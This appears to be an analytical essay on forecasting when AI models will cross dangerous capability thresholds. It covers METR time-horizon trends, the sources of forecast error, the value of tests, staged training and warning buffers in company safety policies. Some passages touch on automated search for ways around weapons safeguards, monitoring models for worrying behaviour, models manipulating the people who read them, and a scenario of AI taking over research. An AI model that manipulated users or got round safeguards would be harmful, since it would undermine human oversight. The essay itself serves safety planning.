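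The forecaster shouldn't subtract all the error in METR's confidence intervals. METR says its intervals have typically reached a factor of two in each direction, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.51 doublings. Subtracting the square of that from 0.25 would give a negative variance. Much of the error comes from the task set being unusually easy or hard, which shifts every model's estimate in the same direction and so doesn't create scatter. For the same reason, METR can compare two models somewhat more precisely than it can measure either one.

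Some kinds of chance don't show up in the scatter either. If a lucky discovery spreads quickly to every developer, all new models improve together, which moves the trend line. Such trend lines also use models that were among the best when they came out, so a run that failed because of a bad seed may never appear on the chart. The scatter therefore puts an upper limit only on chance differences between the models that do appear.

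The forecaster also has to choose a starting point. If Mythos Preview is half a doubling above the line because of luck, the next model will probably be closer to the line, so the forecast should start from the line, and the wait will be 65 days longer than if it started from the model. If Anthropic has found a lasting improvement, the forecast should start from the model.

### Shares of the variance

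To divide up the variance, the forecaster can treat the three doubling times as equally likely. With a starting level of 16 hours, the waits of 301, 443 and 665 days have a standard deviation of 150 days. METR's interval for the starting level is 2.7 doublings wide. If the error is normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is 0.69 doublings, or 90 days at the middle doubling time. The scatter contributes a standard deviation of 65 days.

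Another forecaster might use only the trend since 2023. With METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, the trend's standard deviation is then about 47 days, while the other two figures stay the same. Squaring the standard deviations gives each source's share of the variance:

| Source | Three trends equally likely | Only the trend since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 64% | 15% |
| Starting level | 23% | 56% |
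| Scatter (upper limit on chance) | 12% | 29% |

Two sources that each cover about a year can account for very different shares of the error because their ranges are defined differently. The range for the trend spans three separate estimates, each with a one-in-three chance in the first column, while the range for the level is a 95% interval. The choice of trends also changes the limit on the share due to chance from 12% to 29%, although the models and their training are the same. Anyone who attributes a share of a forecast's error to chance should therefore say which trends they considered and how they weighted them.

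The calculation ignores the correlation between errors in the trend and errors in the level. It also assumes that the trend since 2023 will continue and that only its estimated speed could be wrong. Malo and colleagues make the same assumption in the resampling they used to put a range on their own date for the 167-hour crossing. They drew a new set of models 10,000 times and refitted the line to each set. They say the resulting range reflects variation among the models but not uncertainty about METR's tasks.

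### Labelling the sources

Trend, level and scatter each combine several causes. The table below separates the causes and labels them for the outside forecaster of May 2026.

| Source of error | Kind of uncertainty for this forecaster | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Aleatoric, because the forecaster's model leaves differences between runs of one design to chance | Access to the weights during training, if an early signal of the ability exists |
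| Output sampling | Aleatoric for one attempt at a task, but epistemic for the model's success rate, which more attempts would show | Fixing the random numbers and calculations, so that the attempt gives the same result each time |
| Spending and release decisions | Epistemic if the company has a plan that outsiders can't see | A plan that depends on something still undecided, such as next year's revenue, which the forecaster may have to treat as chance |
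| New methods | Epistemic for methods that a company is already testing. For ideas nobody has had yet, the forecaster can use only the past rate of discovery and treats the timing as chance | Somebody having the idea, or the company publishing its results |
| Step from training loss to ability | Epistemic, since nobody has tested a formula on month-long tasks | Proof that no cheaper calculation can replace the training run, which would make it irreducible before training |
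| Elicitation | Epistemic, because testers could try the same model with better tools | A decision date that comes before anyone can do those tests, which makes it irreducible in practice |
| Scoring | Epistemic if the scorers have a rule but the forecaster doesn't know it | A published rule, which removes the uncertainty |
| Threshold definition | Neither kind until somebody says exactly what would count as crossing | A written definition, after which the forecaster can estimate a probability |
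| Unreleased models | Epistemic for an outsider, though the developer may already know the answer | A job inside the company, or a forecast about what the company will announce |
| Unnamed capabilities | An unposed question, which can affect this forecast through a way of using models that nobody has thought of | Somebody naming the capability |

The definition of the threshold can move the forecast date as much as the trend can. According to Malo and colleagues, the model with a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours in METR's data had an 80% horizon of only 3.1 hours. Going from 3.1 to 167 hours takes 5.8 doublings, or 753 days at the middle doubling time. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore delays the forecast date by about ten months. If "a month" meant 30 days around the clock, the target would be 720 hours and the wait would be 276 days longer.

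The forecast date also depends on how completion times are averaged. When several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than the arithmetic mean does. METR says the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher. If that raised every horizon by the same proportion, the forecast date would be 42 days earlier.

Longer tasks can also differ in kind. METR's tasks are self-contained and none takes a person more than 30 hours, so a forecast of 167 hours extends the scale to more than five times its longest task and is partly about tasks that nobody has written yet. METR points out that most month-long work requires people to cooperate, and asks whether a model with a very long horizon should get feedback from a manager or work alone. It says there is no right answer, since none of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a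 person. Nguyen and Fithian add that longer tasks need not get harder for AI at the same rate as the present ones.

Spending and release decisions also affect the date because a horizon can cross 167 hours only when a new model appears. A smooth trend therefore makes the date look more exact than it is. If a suitable model came out every three months, the crossing would typically be about six weeks later than the trend predicts, and a cancelled release could add another three months. Executives at the company may already know whether a release will be cancelled.

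The row for unreleased models depends on the quantity being forecast. Results inside companies are part of the answer if the question is when any model will have a 167-hour horizon, but they only suggest what may come if the question is limited to public models.

### Checking against past forecasts

Forecasters can check these labels against past forecasts. If chance causes most of the error and affects each forecast separately, the forecasts should sometimes be too early and sometimes too late. Repeated misses in one direction suggest a bias that forecasters could reduce.

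In March 2025, METR's original trend showed time horizons doubling about every seven months, which has so far proved too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, had a horizon of about one hour. Reaching 16 hours from there would have taken four doublings, or 28 months on that trend, but Mythos Preview reached that level in 14. The original trend put the 167-hour crossing in 2030, more than two years later than the middle estimate of June 2027.

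In January 2026, METR said that the original study had done well on this date and on the trend. In the same note, METR reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling about every three and a half months. Both can be true if the recent speed-up is temporary, but the forecaster has reason to give the 196.5-day trend less weight than the other two.

Responding by using only the fastest trend would be risky. METR gave a confidence interval for the trend since 2023 but none for the 89-day trend since 2024, which covers a shorter period. Choosing the period that best matches the latest surprise could replace a forecast that is too late with one that is too early.

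A fairer check is to fit a trend only to earlier results and compare it with later ones. Malo and colleagues did this with models released before and after February 2025, but they caution that such a test can't show whether the trend will continue.

Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for machines that outperform people at every task and 48 years earlier for the full automation of labour. Prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved earlier. If forecasters had been using their information well, their revisions should have been about as likely to be later as earlier.

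But these revisions aren't independent evidence, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and everyone who answered the second had seen the same surprise. A shared shock like this can make many sensible forecasts wrong in the same direction.

A simple formula shows how much difference this makes. If n forecast errors have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as uncertain as the average of

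n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.9 independent ones. If 20 independent and unbiased forecasts all missed in the same direction, bias would be almost the only explanation, since luck would do this about once in 500,000 times. For 20 forecasts that all depended on whether one training method worked, it would be unremarkable.

Forecasts made after the shock help to show whether earlier misses came from the shock or from bias, because forecasters who know about ChatGPT or a new training method can take it into account. If their later forecasts miss in both directions, the shock may have caused the earlier misses. If they keep expecting too little progress on new questions, bias becomes more likely. Forecasts on subjects that the shock shouldn't have affected also help.

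The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, to predict AI progress. These panels have often underestimated it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly claims that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The panels are stronger evidence than general impressions because people notice an ability that arrives early more than one that fails to arrive. Panels record their forecasts in advance, so overestimates and underestimates both count.

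*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, erred in the opposite direction. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and rapidly accelerating progress. When Kokotajlo and colleagues compared the scenario with what had happened, they judged that actual progress had been slower.

A single shock can't easily explain these opposite errors. An unexpected burst of progress would help explain why the panels forecast too little, but it should also have brought actual progress closer to the *AI 2027* forecast or ahead of it. An unexpected slowdown would help explain the error in *AI 2027* but not the panels' error. More likely, the two groups had different ideas about how AI progress works, which is epistemic uncertainty. Finding out which assumptions failed in each case could reduce it.

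The comparison has limits. A scenario describes one possible course of events without giving a probability for each step, so slower progress than it describes does not by itself show that its authors' probabilities were wrong. The scenario's authors also graded their own work. The panels and the scenario covered different questions, and a group can expect too little progress on benchmark scores but too much in the wider economy. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field still has few resolved forecasts for checking anyone's accuracy.

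The forecaster can make the 167-hour forecast easier to check by recording the starting level and doubling time as well as the date. Suppose the forecast was 443 days and the crossing came after 301, 142 days early. Suppose also that later tests with longer tasks showed that Mythos Preview's true horizon was 30 hours. With the right starting level, the forecast would have been 324 days. The wrong level therefore explains 119 days of the error, and a faster trend or luck explains the other 23.

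This division depends slightly on the order of the corrections, because the wait is the number of doublings remaining multiplied by the doubling time. If the remaining difference came entirely from the trend, the true doubling time was about 122 days, and correcting the trend first would attribute 32 days of the error to the trend and 110 to the level. In either order, most of the error came from mismeasuring a model that already existed.

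## Choosing research or monitoring to suit the kind of error

Once forecasters know which kinds of error a forecast is likely to contain, funders have to decide whether to pay for research that improves the forecast, monitoring that detects when a threshold is crossed, or safeguards that depend on neither. Information is worth paying for only if it can arrive in time and change what a company or government does.

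### What a test is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a finished model is over a threshold. If it is, releasing it without safeguards would cause a loss of 100, in whatever units the company uses for both harm and money, while safeguards would cost 10. We assume, for simplicity, that safeguards prevent all of the harm and that a model below the threshold does none.

If the company can't test the model, releasing it without safeguards has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it should add the safeguards and pay 10. If it could find out for certain whether the model needs them, it would pay for safeguards only in the 20% of cases that do, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8, and the company shouldn't pay more than that for any test.

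Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one correctly identifies 80% of models above the threshold (its sensitivity) and 90% of those below it (its specificity).

- The test flags 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of models. Two thirds of these are over the threshold, so the company adds safeguards. This contributes 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 to the expected cost.
- It clears the other 76%, including 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% that it should have caught. A cleared model has a 0.04/0.76 = 5.3% chance of being over the threshold. Releasing it unguarded costs 5.3 on average, which is less than 10, so the company does so. This contributes 0.04 × 100 = 4.

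The total is 6.4, so the test is worth 3.6. If the test cost 5, the company would do better to skip it and buy the safeguards.

Safeguards cost 10 and the harm is 100, so safeguards are worth buying whenever the chance of being over the threshold is above 10%. A test that can't bring the chance below 10% can't change the decision. At the same specificity, a test with a sensitivity of 60% or less can't do this, so a team that puts too little effort into elicitation may be running a worthless test. A test must be better to justify going without safeguards when the possible harm is greater. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the sensitivity would have to be above 96%.

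The company can also make the test more cautious by flagging models at a lower score. Suppose this raises sensitivity to 95% but lowers specificity to 70%. The expected loss falls from 6.4 to 5.3, despite many more false alarms, because a miss counts as ten times as bad as an unneeded safeguard.

This assumes that the result arrives before the release. If it doesn't, the test is worth nothing for this decision, and the company should buy the safeguards at a cost of 10. Sometimes the company can postpone the release. If the test takes three months and each month of delay costs 1, the total is 9.4, so testing is still slightly better. At 2 a month, the total is 12.4, and buying the safeguards without testing is better. The same reasoning applies whether the answer depends on luck in a run that hasn't started, a computation with no shortcut, or a benchmark that takes a year to build.

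Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it. The answers form a triplet of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance, which add up to 1. An expert with (0.2, 0.8, 0) and another with (0.02, 0.08, 0.9) could both report a probability of 20%, and both should buy safeguards if they have to decide today. But the second has seen hardly any evidence, which is a reason to look for a test, while the first may already have used most of the available evidence.

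### Chance: repeat small runs and watch the large one

When the random seed determines which runs cross a threshold, the developer can estimate the probability of a crossing by repeating small runs. To be 95% confident that this probability is below the 10% at which safeguards become worthwhile, the developer needs 29 runs without a crossing, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If one run crosses, the developer needs 46 runs in total, with no other crossings.

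Nobody will train 29 frontier models for this purpose, so the estimate has to come from smaller models or from repeating only the last stage of training. That estimate is good enough for deciding whether to have safeguards ready. Once the large run has started, the developer can learn more by testing its checkpoints or by looking for advance signals like those Howe found in tiny models.

Because runs of the same design can turn out differently by chance, it is also risky to clear one model based on tests of another. Anthropic says in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it will probably analyse similar models together and justify each grouping. That saves effort, and it is reasonable if repeated runs of the same design all fall on the same side of the threshold. If they don't, even models with identical designs need separate tests.

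### No shortcut: train in stages

A developer who can learn the outcome only by training the model can still stop partway. Staged training works because it limits how far the model can get past the threshold before anyone notices.

Suppose a run takes 100 days, the developer tests a saved copy every ten days, and each test takes three days. If training continues during the tests, a model that crosses the threshold just after one checkpoint could train for 13 more days before the developer finds out. If training pauses for each test, the longest delay is ten days of training, but the nine pauses add 27 days to the run. Even a rough forecast of the crossing helps the developer reduce the delay, by testing more often near the expected point and less often before it.

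Much of the danger comes from what people let a model do rather than from training it, so the developer should keep each new checkpoint away from the internet and important internal work until its test results are in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the company's process for reviewing models before internal deployment.

Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, if those risks concern misalignment or automated research. By the time it makes that determination, Anthropic may have been using the model for some time. Outsiders learn about such a model sooner than they otherwise would, but the promise doesn't replace testing the model before use.

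### Missing measurements: buy the observation that separates the explanations

A team short of evidence often collects more of the same kind. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks. It may lack the skill, or its harness may be limiting it and it would complete 60% with a better one. Running another 1,000 tasks with the old harness would give about 20% in either case. Running 20 tasks with the better harness would give about four successes if the model lacks the skill and about twelve if the old harness was limiting it. If the team concludes that the harness was the problem whenever it sees eight or more successes, it will be wrong about 3% of the time when the model lacks the skill and about 2% of the time when the harness was the problem.

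Young gives an exact formula for the value of an observation, measured by how much it reduces epistemic uncertainty about the outcome. With J as the hidden fact, Y as the outcome, Z as the new observation and D as the data so far, the average reduction is

I(J; Z|D) − I(J; Z|Y, D)

The first term is how much Z reveals about the hidden fact. The second is how much Z would still reveal about it to someone who already knew the outcome.

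Suppose J is which of two equally likely training methods a rival company is using, and a leaked document would reveal it. The first term is 1 bit. If the method determines whether the rival's next model crosses the threshold, knowing the outcome would also reveal the method, so the second term is 0 and the document gives the forecast 1 bit of information. If both methods give the same chance of crossing, knowing the outcome reveals nothing about the method. The second term is then also 1 bit, and the document adds nothing to the forecast, even if it is interesting and expensive to obtain.

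Young also offers a check to run before paying for more data of the same kind. A statistically significant fall in epistemic uncertainty as such data accumulate shows that they can help, because the uncertainty never falls when they can't. The absence of a fall doesn't prove that the data are useless. In Young's experiments, the check gave the right answer in all 20 control runs.

The most useful observation for outsiders is often one that a company has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, well below the doubling METR found inside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of that acceleration. A regulator that wants better forecasts may therefore gain more from the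 right to inspect internal results than from a larger panel of outside experts.

Companies still control most of that access. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency of the company's new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that it has concluded is over the threshold for automated AI research. The requirement therefore applies only after the company has answered a question that outsiders could have helped with. However, METR reviewed part of the August report before Anthropic had reached that conclusion, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request a review at any time.

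### Unposed questions: search, report and contain

No one can design a test for an ability that nobody has thought of. A developer can instead have people and models search for abilities without a fixed list, and use the Good–Turing estimate to judge roughly how much the search is still missing.

Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, are one form of search. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system built to match or beat the hundreds of participants in the company's bounty programme at getting past its safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it ran between April and September 2026 and declared the goal met in October. By Anthropic's account, a company can automate a search that used to need many people. But this system looked for new ways around safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which were already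 known dangers. A search for unknown dangers has no such target and is much harder to evaluate.

Incident reports reveal questions that nobody had found by searching. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, companies have two days to report to the European Union's AI Office if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Although these reports come after a harm has occurred, they can prevent another, especially if other developers see them and test their own models for the same ability. Near misses and odd behaviour are worth reporting too, since a new kind of danger may not look serious at first.

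Some safeguards work even if nobody has identified the dangerous ability in advance. Restricting a model's access protects against any attack that needs the blocked access, including attacks nobody has imagined. Releasing a model to a few users first, and keeping the power to withdraw it, limits the damage from almost any surprise. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity inside the company and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Such monitoring can detect unusual behaviour that no test was designed to find.

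These measures have gaps. Isolating a model from the internet doesn't stop it from manipulating the people who read its answers, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. General restrictions also make every harmless use harder.

Without a probability, it is hard to calculate how much to spend on them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* mentions an alternative, the minimax rule, which chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss. In the earlier example, that means paying 10 for safeguards rather than risking 100. But the choice would be the same if the chance of harm were one in a million, so following the rule everywhere would mean paying for protection against any danger anyone could describe. The rule makes more sense for cheap measures that cover many dangers than for expensive ones aimed at a single danger.

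### Forecasting and detection

Unlike a forecast, detection establishes that a model has already crossed a threshold. It can rest on direct evidence about the model, but by itself it gives no lead time. To get advance warning, testers have to look for a lower level of ability that models should reach first. The warning then depends on a small forecast of how long models will take to get from that level to the threshold.

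Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why a company might not wait for detection. Under Anthropic's policy, one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, if AI is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that also credits a bot as an author, follows the company's statements to investors in the autumn of 2026. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it said this had happened before. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

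The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is a finding about a single model and the other is a forecast about the company's research. Benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waited for scores to prove an acceleration would already have finished the accelerated research.

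Later review hasn't settled the date of the crossing either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. When a measurement is this close to the threshold, the exact date of the crossing is a poor basis for deciding when to act.

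A weakness of decisions based on expectation is that outsiders can't check them. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when it expected it. Publishing a range of dates with probabilities would let others score the forecast later.

### How often to test

The warning level has to be low enough that a company has time to wait for the next test, get the results and build the safeguards. If it tests every six months, needs a month for the results and takes five months to build the safeguards, it needs twelve months of warning.

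The warning level should be further below the threshold when progress is faster. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 167 hours and the warning should come twelve months before it is reached. If horizons double every four months, they will double three times in those twelve months, so the warning level should be about 21 hours. If they double every two months, they will double six times, so the warning level should be 2.6 hours. A warning that early will also produce more false alarms, because a great deal can change over six doublings.

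Anthropic once tried to quantify this margin. Its first policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that the warning would come well before a model reached the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. It also said that one set of tests had not been designed to establish the buffer, because the company's techniques couldn't give such predictions confidently. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Its August 2026 risk report lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

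Figures in the current policy show how long such a buffer would last. In Anthropic's illustration, a year of normal progress brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts ln 6/ln 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months, which is enough for a six-month testing interval with four months to spare. If progress becomes twice as fast, the yearly gain is 9 × 9 = 81, and the same buffer lasts only five months. Testing every six months would then be too slow, even if getting the results and putting safeguards in place took no time. AI that speeds up its own development would therefore use up the buffer faster when the company most needed it.

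### What current rules ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the companies that sign it to estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk. METR's (2025) template for a company's safety framework, which is based mainly on the Code, has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". The Code is voluntary. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe it as one way to comply with the AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models.

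Such an estimate is useful to a regulator because the company knows its own plans and unreleased results. It would be more useful if it gave a probability for each period and listed its assumptions, so that the regulator could later see which had failed. The Code also requires detection. BCLP notes that signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The report comes in time for dangers that begin with release, but it may be late for those that begin when a company uses the model internally.

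Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, describing the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The company says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on reasoned arguments about risk. This lets it adapt its tests to new models, but a forecaster can't predict exactly what evidence will lead it to announce a crossing. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder safeguards, which would provide the warning levels that a testing schedule needs.

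Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, testing the finished model can be early enough for the High level. Safeguards for the Critical level apply during development, so OpenAI needs either a forecast or tests during training.

### Two opposite mistakes

One way to misuse the labels is to call an error irreducible as an excuse for not measuring. A developer might say that abilities emerge unpredictably, so regular testing between releases is pointless. But testing can detect an ability even if nobody could predict it. The claim that abilities emerge unpredictably also needs evidence. The developer should be able to say which predictors it has tried on held-out runs, how many seeds it has compared and whether better elicitation changes the scores. If it has done none of this, it doesn't know that the error is irreducible.

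The second mistake, which sounds more scientific than the first, is to call an error reducible to justify waiting for more evidence. The research may collect data that can't distinguish between the explanations, or it may finish after the decision. Waiting can also allow harm to occur. Suppose the harm of 100 in the earlier example builds up evenly over the year after release, and the company releases the model without safeguards while it runs a six-month study. The expected harm during the study is 0.2 × 50 = 10, as much as the safeguards would have cost.

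Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Decision-makers can catch both mistakes by asking which observation would change the decision, what it would cost and when it would arrive. Someone who claims an error is irreducible has to explain why no such observation exists, while anyone who wants to wait has to name one that will arrive in time and say what protection will be in place until then.

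Companies have sometimes acted without settling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but it had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so this protection no longer depended on that difficult judgment.

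### Spending on forecasts or on preparedness

The best argument for investing in forecasts is that nobody can prepare for everything, and forecasts help governments decide what to prepare for first. If ten dangerous abilities each need a safeguard that costs 10 units, protecting against all of them costs 100. A forecast that only two are likely to arrive within three years lets a government spend 20 now and postpone the rest. Some protections, such as securing model weights against well-funded states, can take years to build, and detection alone can't provide that much notice. Forecasting research is also cheap compared with a frontier training run. Better measurements could reduce the largest errors in the 167-hour forecast, which came from the trend and the starting level.

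The case for preparedness rests partly on how often forecasts have been wrong. Outside forecasters underestimated the recent acceleration, and even Anthropic recognised one only after it had happened. The losses are also unequal, because having a safeguard ready a year late may allow a catastrophe, which is far worse than paying for a year of upkeep before it is needed. Preparation also works whether the surprise came from luck, an irreducible computation, a bad test or a question nobody asked.

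A developer can also gain time by pausing releases, without knowing when its models will cross the next threshold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. However, such a pause does little by itself to reduce dangers from models used inside the company, and it gives competitors time to catch up.

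Critics of preparedness can reply that safeguards need a target, because a company that prepares for the wrong danger wastes its money and may wrongly believe it is protected. This objection applies less to general measures, such as limiting access, than to a filter for one kind of weapon.

How to divide the money depends largely on how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose a government expects a crossing in 24 months, with a standard deviation of six months, and wants to be 95% sure of having a safeguard ready first. If the error is normally distributed, the government has to finish the safeguard within 14 months. Research that halved the standard deviation would extend this to 19 months. If the safeguard takes six months to build, the government can wait eight months before starting and use that time to improve the forecast. If it takes 18 months, the project is already four months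 late. Even with the better forecast, the government could wait only one month, so it should begin building before the research is done.
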